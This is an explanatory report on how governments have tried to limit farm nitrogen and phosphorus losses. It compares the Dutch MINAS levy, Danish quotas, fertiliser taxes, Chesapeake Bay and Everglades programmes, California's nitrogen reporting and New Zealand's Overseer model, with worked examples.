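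The EU's Nitrates Directive of 1991 aimed to keep nitrate in groundwater below 50 mg per litre. It required governments to do this mainly by limiting manure to 170 kg of nitrogen per hectare. Dutch farmers, who have a long growing season, were used to spreading more. Their government thought it could reach the same goal more cheaply by letting farmers choose their methods and charging them based on the result, so it launched MINAS in 1998.

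MINAS treated the farm as a box and counted what crossed the gate:

taxable surplus = nitrogen entering − nitrogen leaving − (levy-free surplus × hectares)

Nitrogen entered in fertiliser, feed, animals and manure, and left in milk, meat, animals, crops and manure. Grass that a farm's own cows ate never crossed the gate, so nobody had to measure it. Phosphorus had a separate account. The levy-free surplus was the loss that the government accepted as unavoidable, and it shrank over time:

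| Year | Arable, clay or peat (kg/ha) | Arable, dry sand (kg/ha) | Grass, clay or peat (kg/ha) | Grass, dry sand (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–99 | 175 | 175 | 300 | 300 |
| 2000 | 150 | 150 | 275 | 275 |
| 2001 | 150 | 125 | 250 | 250 |
| 2002 | 150 | 100 | 220 | 190 |
| 2003 | 100 | 60 | 180 | 140 |

The nitrogen levy began at €0.68 per kilogram. In 2002 the government raised it to between €2.53 and €5.07, roughly five to ten times the price of nitrogen in fertiliser.

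A hypothetical dairy farm with 50 hectares of grass on clay buys 9,000 kg of nitrogen in fertiliser and 7,500 kg in feed, and sells 4,000 kg in milk and cattle, leaving a surplus of 12,500 kg, or 250 kg/ha. It would have owed nothing in 1998, but by 2003 it would have been 70 kg/ha over the allowance and owed at least €8,855. Buying 3,500 kg less nitrogen in fertiliser would have removed the bill, and also saved money on fertiliser if the grass still grew well enough. The wheat field in the worked balance, with a surplus of 53.5 kg/ha, would have owed nothing in any year.

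Until 2001, the system exempted farms with few animals per hectare from submitting accounts, as long as they stayed below a limit on the phosphate they brought in (Léger 2002, *Opinion of Advocate General Léger*).

### Smaller surpluses, but stubborn nitrate

The Dutch nitrogen surplus had hardly changed for years before MINAS. *Mineral surplus in agriculture drops sharply* (Olsthoorn and Fong, 2005) reports that it was 34% lower in 2002 than in 1997. *Economic and environmental effects of the manure policy in the Netherlands* (2004) reports that dairy farms cut their surplus by about 50 kg/ha at little or no cost. Many had been wasting nitrogen, so they could buy less of it by improving feeding and grassland management.

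Pig and poultry farms had fewer cheap options, and the same evaluation found that MINAS raised their costs. They had little land of their own, so they had to pay arable farmers to take their manure.

Groundwater improved more slowly than farming changed, according to two reports published in the same month. The official evaluation, RIVM's *Mineralen beter geregeld* (2004), found that nitrate had fallen substantially but was still above 50 mg per litre on soils that leach easily. *Economic and environmental effects of the manure policy in the Netherlands* describes only a small decrease in nitrate in the upper groundwater and no other visible improvement in the environment.

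This was partly because the allowances were generous for most of the scheme's life. On dry sandy soils, the nitrogen surplus has to fall below 60 to 140 kg/ha, depending on land use, to bring nitrate under the limit, according to *Environmental effects of manure policy options in The Netherlands*. MINAS did not lower its allowances to those figures until 2003. In 1999, a sandy grassland farm could therefore obey the rules with a surplus more than twice what would keep its groundwater under the nitrate limit. RIVM found that farms largely met the MINAS standards but did not reach the real goal of applying only about as much as crops remove.

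### How much of the fall was due to the levy?

The timing suggests that MINAS had an effect, but several other things changed at once. Swine fever struck in 1997 and 1998, and the government cut every pig farmer's production quota by 10% in 1998. An EU quota capped milk output (Jonkers, 2005, *Reducing the use of chemical fertilizer in the Netherlands*). RIVM judged the national ceilings on animal numbers very effective because they stopped the large, profitable farms from expanding. With fewer animals, a country imports less feed and so has a smaller surplus, even if no farmer fertilises more carefully.

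Later events show how much herd size matters. According to Statistics Netherlands' *Nutrient surplus in agriculture*, cattle numbers grew between 2014 and 2016, long after MINAS had ended, and nutrient surpluses rose with them. Measures to reduce phosphate shrank the herd from 2017.

However, farmers cut their inputs by more than the surplus fell, because the grass they harvested also removed less nitrogen. Olsthoorn and Fong found that the nitrogen removed in grass had dropped by 30% since 1990, as farms had less grassland and the grass grew less and contained less nitrogen.

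The dairy result is stronger evidence for the levy than the national total, because dairy farmers could respond directly by buying less fertiliser. A better test would compare farms that MINAS covered from 1998 with similar farms that were exempt until 2001. Animal disease, milk quotas and fertiliser prices would have affected both groups, but only the first group faced the levy before 2001.

According to provisional figures, the surplus stopped falling in 2003, even though the levy had just risen about fourfold. Many farms may already have been under their limits, and many others had stopped paying the levy by then.

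### Why pig farmers stopped paying

The levy applied to the difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either could create a large bill. Suppose 10,000 kg of nitrogen enters a farm and 9,500 kg leaves it, a surplus of 500 kg. If the records understate the nitrogen leaving by 5%, the recorded surplus is 975 kg.

Pig farms suffered most from such errors because so much nitrogen passed through so little land. An average fattening farm had places for about 1,000 pigs and only 5.2 hectares. On dry sand, its allowance in 2003 was 60 kg of nitrogen per hectare, or 312 kg in total. The government's standard figure for the nitrogen in a pig was too low by about 1 gram per kilogram of live weight, partly because it ignored the contents of the stomach. If the farm fattened 3,000 pigs a year and each gained 85 kg, this error alone would wrongly count 255 kg of nitrogen as leaked, using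 up four-fifths of the allowance.

Wright and Mallia list other errors, mostly in measuring phosphorus:

- Samples taken while a truck was being filled had a random error of about 16%.
- Nine approved laboratories received the same pig manure and gave results that differed by up to 26%.
- Phosphorus sank to the bottom of storage pits and stayed there when the farmer pumped the manure out, so it seemed to have escaped.

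The government had considered using average figures for manure instead of sampling every truckload. But manure varied so much between farms that about a third of samples differed from the average by more than 47%. Using averages would have overcharged some farmers and undercharged others.

About half of Dutch pig producers were charged levies that were at least partly unjustified, and some bills reached €70,000. A radical pig farmers' union commissioned research into the errors, and farmers used the results to challenge their bills in court. Other farmers then refused to pay, including some in sectors where the errors were smaller. Fraud spread as farmers learned the loopholes. One was built into the accounts, which left out phosphorus in manufactured fertiliser.

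The office that collected the levies grew from about 100 staff in 1996 to 678 in 2001. It spent €52 million in 2002, four times the original forecast. That year it received 11,000 objections and appeals about MINAS.

Wright's earlier paper, *The Failure Of The Dutch MINAS Policy* (2006), blames the attempt to measure every farm so precisely and says a simpler system might have been better. Wright's later paper with Mallia adds that researchers had concentrated on dairy farms and overlooked what the errors would do to pig farms. Both papers rely on a small set of interviews from late 2003. The only farmer interviewed was vice-chair of the pig farmers' union, and the interviews could not show whether pollution had fallen. The evidence of administrative trouble is stronger because it also comes from the levy office's accounts.

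These criticisms are compatible with the official evaluations. The levy worked reasonably well on dairy farms, which had cheap ways to save nitrogen and enough land that errors in the accounts mattered less. But many pig farmers with almost no land were charged because of those errors.

### The court ruling and the limits that followed

The European Commission took the Netherlands to court in 2000 for failing to apply the Nitrates Directive. It argued that a farmer could pay the Dutch levy and carry on polluting. It also cited evidence that at least 10% of surveyed farmers preferred to pay, because the levy cost little more than transporting manure elsewhere.

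On 2 October 2003, the European Court of Justice ruled against the Netherlands in *Commission v. Kingdom of the Netherlands*, holding that the directive required limits on what farmers put on the land. MINAS acted too late in the nitrogen cycle. By the time a farm exceeded its permitted loss, it had already contributed to pollution, which charging the farmer could not undo.

The judges rejected the method, so they did not need to decide whether the allowances were too high or the levy too low. They considered only the rules in force on 6 December 1999, before the government tightened them. The ruling is therefore poor evidence about how well a surplus levy can work. Léger records that the Commission asked only for a declaration and its legal costs, so Wright and Mallia's statement that the Netherlands was fined €250 million looks like a mistake.

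In 2006 the government replaced MINAS with limits on how much nitrogen farmers could apply, both in manure and in total. The directive's manure limit of 170 kg/ha applied to arable land, while many grassland farms could use up to 250 kg/ha under an exemption that the Commission has since phased out. Farmers no longer paid for apparent nitrogen losses caused by bad manure samples, but they also lost the reward for using nitrogen more efficiently than the limits required.

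RIVM predicted that under such limits about 20% of farmland would still exceed the nitrate standard in 2030. The OECD reports that Dutch surpluses have not fallen further since 2010.

### Danish quotas

Denmark limited nitrogen inputs from the start. From 1998 each farm had a quota about 10% below the best dose for its crops, with significant fines for exceeding it (Braathen, 2007). The government calculated the quota from the farm's crops and soils, and farmers had to count part of the nitrogen in their manure towards it. Suppliers reported their fertiliser sales, so officials could check each farm's accounts against its purchases.

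The maize example shows why a cut of this size cost farmers little at first. The most profitable dose in that example is 183 kg/ha. A quota 10% lower, at 165 kg/ha, reduces profit by 0.15 × 18.3², or 50 kg of maize per hectare, worth about $8. But the loss grows with the square of the cut, so a quota 20% below the optimum costs four times as much, about $32 per hectare.

The Danish government capped the country's total nitrogen use. Crop yields and the economically optimal doses rose under the cap, and by 2015 the quotas were almost 20% below the optimum. Farmers complained about lost yield and low protein in their wheat. Parliament voted for a package that raised the quotas back to the economic optimum over 2016 and 2017.

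Over about thirty years of successive action plans, Denmark's average nitrogen surplus fell from roughly 170 kg/ha to below 100, and leaching from the root zone halved. The amount of nitrogen reaching the coast fell by almost half after 1990. The quotas caused only part of these reductions, because the plans also required farmers to store manure, use it more efficiently and grow cover crops in autumn. Better sewage treatment also reduced the nitrogen reaching the coast.

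From 1993 the EU also cut its guaranteed cereal prices by about a third, which reduced the return on each kilogram of fertiliser and so encouraged farmers to use less. In the maize example, a price cut of that size lowers the best dose from 183 to 175 kg/ha, even without a quota. Much of Denmark's progress came before 1998, so the quotas cannot explain that part.

Farmers could get around the quota by overstating expected yields or buying fertiliser abroad. The more basic weakness was that the quota depended little on where the nitrogen would end up. It restricted a field whose nitrate mostly broke down underground about as tightly as one that drained straight into a fjord.

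The policy that replaced it sets different requirements for different places. The government calculates how much nitrogen each coastal catchment must keep out of the water, and pays farmers who volunteer to grow extra cover crops or take similar measures. If too few volunteer, it can impose the remaining measures without compensation. This combines payments with a threat like the one Segerson and Wu proposed. A political agreement in 2024 went further, with plans to turn large areas of farmland into forest and wetland and to tighten nitrogen regulation from 2027.

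### Taxes on fertiliser

A fertiliser tax avoids most of the bookkeeping because a government can collect it from a few manufacturers and importers. Finland, Sweden, Austria and Norway introduced one in the 1970s and 1980s. Austria and Finland dropped theirs around the time they joined the EU in 1995, Norway did the same a few years later, and Sweden ended its tax at the end of 2009.

The taxes were low compared with what it would take to change a farmer's dose. In the 1990s Sweden's was about a fifth of the price of nitrogen. In the maize example, a tax of that size lowers the most profitable dose from 183 to 180 kg/ha. Matching the 10% cut under a Danish-style quota would take a tax of 110%:

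| | Dose (kg/ha) | Lost profit from the lower dose ($/ha) | Tax paid ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 183 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax of 20% | 180 | 0.3 | 28 |
| Tax of 110% | 165 | 8 | 143 |
| Quota of 165 kg/ha | 165 | 8 | 0 |

The quota and the higher tax have the same effect on the field, but the tax costs the farmer almost twenty times as much. As with an ambient charge, the government could refund a fixed sum without weakening the incentive. Without a refund, farmers have good reason to prefer an equally strict quota.

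Farmers can also avoid a fertiliser tax by using more manure. According to Wright and Mallia, this was one reason the Dutch government chose MINAS instead. Another was that the tax does not reward a farmer who uses the same fertiliser more carefully. Where manure is plentiful, the tax could encourage livestock farmers to waste less of it, but it would not reduce the total amount.

The effect on water is hard to detect, because ordinary differences between wet and dry years would mask the effect of a 3 kg/ha cut. Sales figures alone are little help either. Farmers respond to the price of nitrogen relative to the price of their crop, so a 25% fertiliser tax and a 20% fall in the price of maize lead to the same dose.

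### Voluntary measures in the Chesapeake Bay

The United States has mostly paid farmers to pollute less instead of charging them for polluting. The federal Clean Water Act regulates factories, sewage works and large animal-feeding operations, but not other farm runoff. A 2007 article in the economics magazine Choices attributes this to the difficulty of tracing runoff and to fears that regulation would make farmers less competitive abroad and reduce their profits. Government programmes offer money for "best management practices" such as cover crops, strips of vegetation beside streams and better manure storage. The article concludes that this approach failed to solve the problem, partly because public budgets were too small.

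The largest test is in the Chesapeake Bay, on the US Atlantic coast. In 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency set a limit on the nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment entering the bay from six states and the District of Columbia. These governments had until 2025 to put in place enough measures to meet it. The limit binds the governments and the sewage works they license, but most farms have no enforceable limit of their own. Some states add rules for farms, such as compulsory nutrient plans.

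The governments missed the nitrogen target. By 2024 their measures were on course to deliver a little under 60% of the required reduction. That figure comes largely from a model in which each hectare of cover crop or stream-side planting has an assumed benefit. Upgrades to sewage works account for much of the real progress. In the early 2020s only about 30% of the bay's tidal waters met the quality standards. In December 2025 the governments adopted a revised agreement that moved the main deadline to 2040.

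Farmers adopted many of the practices, but the payments let them choose the ones that suited them. Joining the programme is voluntary, and the farms with the worst losses have no special reason to join. A farmer can also take the money and increase pollution elsewhere. Choices gives the example of someone who plants a strip of vegetation along a stream, then ploughs new land to replace the lost crop area.

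Changes in livestock numbers and crop prices can outweigh the effect of the payments. Poultry and dairy farms bring nitrogen into the region in feed, and much of it ends up in manure, so a growing flock can offset the reduction in nitrogen loss from a new cover crop. High maize prices encourage farmers to plant more maize, which leaks a lot of nitrogen. The model's count of practices cannot separate these influences, and river measurements combine them with the effects of weather and of nitrate that left the fields decades ago.

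Several states have tried to bring in private money through credit trading. A sewage works that needs to reduce its pollution can instead pay a farmer to reduce farm pollution, if that is cheaper. The article in Choices found that two of the more successful early schemes, in Connecticut and North Carolina, involved trades only between sewage works and similar sources. Farm credits were harder to sell because nobody could measure exactly how much pollution the farmer had prevented. Many schemes also required buyers to purchase more than one kilogram of estimated farm reductions for each kilogram they discharged, which made the credits less attractive.

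Trading can also leave farmers who acted early worse off than those who waited. If a scheme pays for improvements on current practice, a farmer who planted cover crops ten years ago can't sell credits for them, while a neighbour who has never planted them can earn money by starting.

### A shared limit in the Everglades

Florida is a rare American exception to voluntary control, though for phosphorus rather than nitrogen. Phosphorus from the Everglades Agricultural Area, mostly planted with sugarcane, fed invasive plants in the wetlands to the south. After a federal lawsuit, Florida passed the Everglades Forever Act in 1994. The act requires farmers to adopt approved practices and to keep their combined phosphorus runoff at least 25% below its 1979–1988 level, adjusted for rainfall. No farm faces a penalty for its own runoff as long as the group meets the target.

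The act also created a land tax with a discount for good results. The full rate rose over time. For every percentage point by which the whole area's phosphorus cut exceeded 25%, all farmers earned a credit, but credits could not lower the tax below $24.89 per acre. The figures below follow from the text published by the Florida Senate:

| Tax notices | Full tax ($ per acre) | Credit per point above 25% ($ per acre) | Cut that brought the tax down to the minimum |
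|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1997 | 24.89 | 0.33 | Already at the minimum |
| 1998–2001 | 27 | 0.54 | 29% |
| 2002–2005 | 31 | 0.61 | 35% |
| 2006–2013 | 35 | 0.65 | 41% |

This is less demanding than the ambient charge in economic theory. Once the area's phosphorus cut passed 41%, a further cut saved farmers no more tax that year. Farmers could save extra credits for later, but the act cancelled any left over after 2013. The credit also gave small farms little reason to act, because the law rounded the area's result to a whole percentage point. A farm with 0.06% of the land could eliminate all its phosphorus without changing anybody's tax. To give individual farms a stronger reason to act, the law also let any farm pay the minimum tax if it cut its own phosphorus by a required amount, which was 45% in the final years.

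*Compelling collective action* (Yoder, 2019) reports that over 22 years, farms kept their phosphorus 55% below the baseline on average, far better than the law required, and met the shared target every year. They tested soil before fertilising, trapped sediment in canals and held rainwater on their fields for longer before pumping it out. Most farms improved, so the reduction did not come only from a few large companies.

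Some farms did rely on their neighbours. Yoder, Roy Chowdhury and Hauck examined the area's 166 small drainage basins in *Watershed restoration in the Florida Everglades*. Phosphorus fell in many of them but often didn't keep falling, and it rose significantly in a few. A scientist quoted by WLRN (2016) complained that an average target lets bad neighbours rely on good ones. The scientist was also surprised by the large first-year cut, since new practices usually take several years to show results. One possible explanation is that the baseline was easy to beat.

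The area suits a shared limit unusually well. Two sugar companies and one cooperative manage about 95% of the land, so a few organisations can coordinate most of the farming. Water leaves through pumps where officials can measure it, which also makes cheating difficult. Bao points out that the pollution is therefore traceable, even though the law treats it as untraceable. Bao also estimates that a market-based incentive could have achieved the same total cut with 20% lower compliance costs. Nitrate seeping into groundwater below hundreds of independent farms would be much harder to manage this way.

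The discount probably explains little of the success. Since 2014 the tax has been a flat $25 per acre, regardless of water quality, and it is due to fall to $20 in 2027. Yet farmers cut phosphorus by 62% in the year to April 2025, compared with an average of 57% since 1996, according to Florida Politics' *South Florida farmers again beat benchmark*. Florida Farm Bureau's *Everglades Farmers Nearly Triple Phosphorus Reduction Goal* (2026) reports a 65% cut the following year. The compulsory practices, the shared limit and the threat of stricter rules remained after the discount ended. Livestock numbers cannot explain the result either, because the area grows mainly sugarcane.

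The wetlands have benefited, but farmers are only partly responsible. The average phosphorus concentration in the Everglades fell from 24 parts per billion in 1979–1983 to 9 in 2011–2016. Much of the water first passes through artificial marshes, which remove about 80% of the phosphorus they receive, according to WGCU's *Florida on track to flunk Everglades pollution rules* (2026). If farms release 45% of the phosphorus they once did and the marshes remove 80% of that, 9% of the original amount reaches the Everglades. The marshes alone would reduce it to 20%, and the farm measures alone to 45%.

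Even together they have not been enough to meet newer limits on phosphorus in the water leaving the marshes. None of the marshes fully complied in the latest assessment, according to Inside Climate News' *Pollution Persists in the Florida Everglades Despite 40-Year Restoration Effort, Report Says*. State officials blamed heavy rain in June 2024 for some of the extra phosphorus. Scientists told WGCU that the marshes are already near maximum capacity. The Everglades Foundation (2026), a campaign group, wants Florida to buy roughly 100,000 acres of farmland for more marshes and reservoirs. The farmers are meeting a target that the state set more than thirty years ago and have no financial reward for going further.

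## Can nitrogen losses be measured well enough to enforce a limit?

A regulator can enforce a limit on the nitrogen that farmers report applying and harvesting, but only rarely on the nitrogen their farms lose. Direct measurement works where a field drains into a pipe. Elsewhere, regulators rely on records and models, whose errors can exceed the difference between a farm that meets the limit and one that doesn't. In New Zealand, an update to one model put farms over their legal limits although nothing had changed on the land.

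### Five ways to watch a farm

The table compares the methods in general terms, with water sensors split into two rows.

| Method | What it observes | Main source of error | Delay | Cost | Identifies the farm? | How a farmer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm records | Nitrogen applied and harvested | Misreporting, standard figures for crop nitrogen | Months | Low, mostly paperwork | Yes, unless reports are anonymous | Leave out fertiliser or overstate the harvest |
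| Crop and soil tests | Nitrogen in a sample on one day | Patchy fields, rapid change | Days to weeks | Moderate, for every test | Yes | Choose a favourable spot or date |
| Sensors in field drains | Flow and nitrate in a pipe | Water that bypasses the pipe | Minutes to months | High per field | Yes, if only one farm uses the drain | Send water another way |
| Sensors in rivers and wells | Nitrate in shared water | Weather, old nitrate, other sources | Up to decades after a change on the farm | High per site, low per farm | Rarely | Rely on neighbours to cut their losses |
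| Satellites | Light reflected by crops and soil | Estimating nitrogen from leaf colour | Days, longer under cloud | Low per hectare | Yes, with a map of fields | Grow a thin cover crop that takes up little nitrate |
| Computer models | Nothing directly | Missing processes, wrong inputs | None once the data exist | Low per farm, high to develop | Yes | Enter false data or exploit what the model omits |

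A soil test measures the nitrate still in the root zone. A low result can mean that the farmer applied the right amount, or that the excess has already leached. Suppose a field has 60 kg/ha of nitrate nitrogen left at harvest and autumn rain washes 40 of it into the groundwater. A test would find 60 kg/ha in September but only 20 in December, so the field would look better because of the leaching. A regulator who used such tests would have to set the sampling date.

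The Statewide Agricultural Expert Panel (2026), which advises California's water regulator, recommends soil nitrate tests for deciding how much fertiliser a crop needs. But it advises against including soil nitrogen in the figures that growers report, because microbes, roots and water change it quickly.

Drain sensors come closest to measuring the loss itself, provided they record flow as well as concentration, as the Illinois researchers' sensors do. If 200 mm of water drains from a field at 10 mg of nitrate nitrogen per litre, it carries 20 kg/ha. If 100 mm drains at 15 mg per litre, it carries only 15 kg/ha, despite the higher concentration. The California panel says that where drains or hard surfaces collect the water, direct monitoring may be easier and more accurate than bookkeeping. Drain sensors miss any nitrate that seeps below the drains.

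On land without drains, measuring how much nitrogen escapes requires a research project. The panel proposes test sites that each cover a single field, orchard or vineyard, with at least ten monitoring wells and at least ten years of measurements. Researchers would use these sites to check cheaper estimates. No regulator could afford to monitor every field this way.

Satellites record light from the surface, so they cannot detect nitrate below the roots. Estimates of a crop's nitrogen from its colour can also go wrong, as they did when the Bavarian tractor sensor misread wheat yellowed by cold as short of nitrogen. Satellites are more useful for checking what farmers report. For example, growers on California's Central Coast get credit for winter cover crops, and an image of bare soil in January would contradict a claim for that credit.

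### California's farm records

California's Irrigated Lands Regulatory Program relies mainly on farm records. Growers report the nitrogen they apply (A) and the nitrogen they remove (R), and the main measure is the difference:

A − R = nitrogen in fertiliser, compost and irrigation water − nitrogen in the harvest and in the new wood of trees and vines

This is close to the nitrogen surplus in the worked balance, but leaves out deposition from the air. Growers also see the ratio A/R, which shows how efficiently they use nitrogen but not how much is at risk of being lost. A grower who applies 100 kg/ha and removes 80 has the same ratio as one who applies 300 and removes 240, but the second has three times the surplus.

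The panel relates these figures to the legal limit for drinking water, which is 10 mg of nitrate nitrogen per litre. If about 300 mm of water a year soaks down to the groundwater, a loss of 30 kg/ha brings that water to the limit. Regulators use a benchmark of about 35 kg/ha in the Central Valley and 56 kg/ha on the Central Coast, where more water soaks down and dilutes the nitrate. The panel decided it lacked the scientific basis to recommend protective limits for particular regions or crops. Streams dilute the water in some wells, and microbes remove some nitrate on the way.

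The two regions also handle the records differently. On the Central Coast, the regional water board receives each ranch's identity and size. According to California Water Boards, 3,289 ranches reported their nitrogen applications in 2023. Reports that also include nitrogen removed became compulsory in 2024 where groundwater is most vulnerable and will cover the remaining areas by 2028.

In the Central Valley, growers report to local coalitions, which publish anonymous figures for each field but leave out its size. The board can inspect the original records. According to CDFA, the state's agriculture department, growers report their yield and the coalition converts it into nitrogen removed. A wrong conversion figure can badly distort the surplus, as the standard figure for pigs did under MINAS.

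Some of the results are hard to believe. Of the more than 5,200 fields in one coalition's report for 2023, about 1,300 have an A − R of zero or less, and about 600 more have extremely low values. Some of these crops may be using up nitrogen stored in the soil, and crops such as alfalfa take nitrogen from the air, which A does not count. But unreported fertiliser or exaggerated harvests would produce the same figures. The panel wants coalitions to investigate implausibly low values as they do high ones.

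One check is to compare growers' reports with fertiliser sales. The panel scaled up the growers' figures for 2022 to the whole state and added estimates for lawns and ornamental plants, which gave about 560,000 tons of nitrogen. Recorded sales were 700,000 tons. If farmers had used the whole 140,000-ton difference, their true use would be 31% higher than the estimate based on their reports. But dealers may have sold some of it to other states, and sales rose by nearly as much, 135,000 tons, the following year. The comparison could reveal widespread under-reporting, but not which growers were responsible.

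*Same Farms, Different Answers* (Kerlin, 2026) describes a similar problem with estimates of surplus nitrogen. Researchers at the University of California, Davis found that different datasets gave different surpluses for the same farms. California's Central Valley has five such datasets. Most of the United States has only one or two, the Department of Agriculture's survey and census, so a similar disagreement elsewhere could go unnoticed.

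The same farm can have different A − R figures depending on how the rules treat nitrogen in irrigation water. Suppose a grower irrigates with 750 mm of water containing 10 mg of nitrate nitrogen per litre, but the crop uses only 500 mm. The Central Valley's rules include all 75 kg/ha of nitrogen in that water, while the Central Coast's exclude nitrogen in water beyond the crop's needs and so include only 50 kg/ha. If the grower also applies 150 kg/ha of nitrogen in fertiliser and removes 150 kg/ha in the harvest, A − R is 75 kg/ha in the Central Valley and 50 kg/ha on the Central Coast. The Central Coast rule encourages growers to replace some fertiliser with nitrate already in the groundwater, but it makes the two regions' figures hard to compare.

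The panel recommends using three-year averages for enforcement. Suppose a grower's true surplus is 10 kg/ha below the limit, and each year's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 kg/ha. A single year's estimate would show a false violation 31% of the time, and a three-year average 19%. Averaging does not reduce an error that repeats every year, such as a wrong figure for the nitrogen in a crop.

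The panel therefore suggests setting enforceable limits at a level that nearly all growers can meet within three to five years, and using stricter figures as targets without penalties. It also advises against enforcement based on audits in the first two or three years, when growers make many honest mistakes. It warns that publishing too much detail about each farm could make growers report less accurately. Even imperfect records are useful for comparing growers. *Analyzing Trends in Nitrogen Management in California's Central Valley*, a study of four years of one coalition's data, could separate crops with a nitrogen surplus, such as walnuts, from others.

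### Why the water responds late

Cutting fertiliser can change the nitrate in a field drain within a season, as it did at Waseca. Wells and rivers respond much more slowly, because old nitrate is still reaching them.

The California panel cites evidence from the Central Valley that nitrate in groundwater in the 2000s matched land use in the mid-1970s better than land use in 1990. A regulator who used wells there to check farm records would therefore be checking records from about thirty years earlier. On the Central Coast, water takes less than 40 years on average to reach most wells at risk from nitrate. Some water in the Central Valley's deeper wells is much more than 100 years old.

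A well also mixes water of different ages, so improvement arrives gradually. Suppose a well draws equally on water that is between 10 and 30 years old, and contains 16 mg of nitrate nitrogen per litre. Farmers above it halve their losses today:

| Years after the cut | Nitrate nitrogen in the well (mg per litre) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 25 | 10 |
| 30 | 8 |

The nitrogen level in the well does not change for a decade and takes 25 years to fall to the legal limit. Until then, a regulator cannot use the well's readings to tell these farmers from others who are only now starting to cut their losses.

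Nitrogen is easier to trace to its source in some wells than in others. A household well typically draws water from one or two acres, which may belong to a single farm, although that farm may have changed owners since the water fell as rain. A large supply well can draw on 300 to 1,000 acres.

Nutrients can also take years to reach rivers. Water Online's *Excess Nutrients Can Lie Dormant In Soil For Years Before Polluting Rivers* reports US Geological Survey research that found nutrient pollution rose in many American rivers between 2000 and 2020, mainly because of old nitrogen and phosphorus from soil and groundwater. Pollution in a river can therefore increase even while nearby farms are reducing their nutrient losses.

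Climate also makes it harder to tell how much of the nitrate in a river comes from farms. *Nitrate pollution in rivers linked to dry climates, not just human activity* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 7,000 river sites worldwide, in which hot, dry conditions raised nitrate concentrations even where there were no farms or towns. A regulator who blamed farmers for every rise during a drought would therefore sometimes be wrong.

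Weather can also hide an improvement. Suppose a river's yearly nitrate load has a standard deviation of 30% of its average, and farmers cut the average load by 10%. For the measured cut to be twice its standard error, a regulator would need about 72 years of data from before the cut and 72 from after. If adjusting for rain and flow reduces the standard deviation to 10%, the regulator would need about eight years of each.

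### How Overseer became a legal test

Models estimate nitrogen losses without the wait, so New Zealand's regional councils turned to Overseer, software created in the 1980s to help farmers decide how much fertiliser to use. A farmer enters livestock numbers, fertiliser, feed and crop yields, and the model estimates where the nutrients go, including how much nitrate leaches.

The Ministry for the Environment and Ministry for Primary Industries' *Government response to the findings of the Overseer peer review report* (2021) describes how councils began using the Overseer model for water management around 2005. They relied on it more after 2011, when national policy pushed them to put numbers on farm pollution. Some set limits on leaching and required farmers to use the model to show that they complied. A farmer comparing two fertiliser plans can work with a rough estimate, but under a legal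 limit the same estimate can determine whether the farm may operate.

The problem was clearest in Manawatū-Whanganui, a North Island farming region governed by Horizons Regional Council. The council's One Plan set maximum nitrogen leaching figures based on the version of Overseer then in use. According to Federated Farmers (2026), the national farmers' lobby, a 2015 software update raised the leaching estimates and put 167 dairy farms over their limits on paper.

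Horizons Regional Council's *Plan Change 2* confirms that new versions of the model raised estimated losses, sometimes by a lot, even where neither the farm nor its actual leaching had changed. The number of affected farms is less certain. The council refers to about 250, while NZ Herald counted 118 dairy farms and 60 commercial vegetable growers who could not apply for consent.

The update may have brought the estimates closer to the truth, in which case the farms had always leached more than the plan assumed. But the higher estimates led to weaker control, because Horizons Regional Council's own policies prevented it from granting consent to farms above the limits, and strict enforcement could have ruined some of them. Those farms carried on without consents, and the council acknowledges that they were in effect unregulated.

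### The science panel's verdict

In 2018 the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, an independent watchdog, found it hard to tell whether the Overseer model's estimates were accurate and called for an expert review. The government appointed a science panel, which reported in 2021. The panel had no confidence that the model could show whether a change in farm management raised or lowered nutrient losses, let alone by how much.

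It found several faults in the model's structure:

- Overseer used climate figures averaged over 30 years, so it could not represent a particular storm or wet season.
- It treated the soil as a single uniform layer, which limited its ability to simulate drainage.
- It concentrated on nitrate leaching and did not adequately capture water flowing over the surface, or the other forms of nitrogen that such water can carry.
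- Its nitrogen inputs and outputs did not balance, so some nitrogen simply went missing in the calculation.

The panel also rejected the argument, which many users had made, that wrong totals did not matter as long as the model compared options correctly. Suppose a new practice cuts leaching from 40 to 30 kg/ha but raises surface losses from 5 to 20 kg/ha. The total rises from 45 to 50 kg/ha, but a model that counts only leaching shows an improvement of 10 kg/ha.

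The panel did not compare Overseer's estimates with field measurements. It argued that such a comparison is useful only if the model's structure is sound. Its review therefore gave strong reasons to distrust the estimates without showing how large their errors were.

The government kept supporting Overseer because existing plans and consents depended on it, but warned councils not to rely on it alone. The Commissioner called this approach risky and wanted councils to separate the model from their rules. The Commissioner also objected to the model's ownership. The Ministry for Primary Industries shared the rights with the research institute AgResearch and a company owned by the country's two main fertiliser manufacturers, and outsiders could not inspect all of the software.

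### Redevelopment, a court decision and a retreat

Overseer's developers then revised the model. According to Horizons Regional Council's *Horizons and Overseer*, the programme's August 2023 report addressed the panel's main concerns, and validation showed a strong correlation between measured and modelled nitrate losses. The Ministry for the Environment revised its guidance and again supported using Overseer in regulation. The ministry's *Responding to the Overseer model redevelopment review* describes this guidance as help for councils, not government direction.

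A strong correlation is encouraging but not enough to make a model fit to enforce a limit. Suppose three farms lose 20, 40 and 60 kg/ha, and the model estimates 40, 60 and 80. The correlation is perfect, but the second farm would wrongly fail a limit of 50. A correlation across farms also doesn't show that the model predicts what happens when one farm changes its practices, which was the panel's central doubt. In 2021 the Commissioner warned that better climate and soil-water calculations would make Overseer credible mainly on flat, free-draining land. The model would still not show what happens to nitrogen more than 60 cm below the surface.

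Horizons had meanwhile proposed new rules, Plan Change 2, to give the stranded farms a route to consent. The rules handle software updates through reference files, which are stored descriptions of farms. When a new version changes the leaching figures, the council reruns the files and adjusts its limits to match (Horizons Regional Council, *Plan Change 2 consenting information*). The Environment Court (2026) accepted this method in its final decision in June and found no problem with using it across versions.

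In an invented example, an update raises the reference farm's estimate from 20 to 26 kg/ha, so the limit also rises from 20 to 26. A farm whose estimate rises from 18 to 23 therefore still complies. But if the update raises estimates more for another farm's soil, and its estimate goes from 18 to 29, that farm exceeds the limit without having changed anything.

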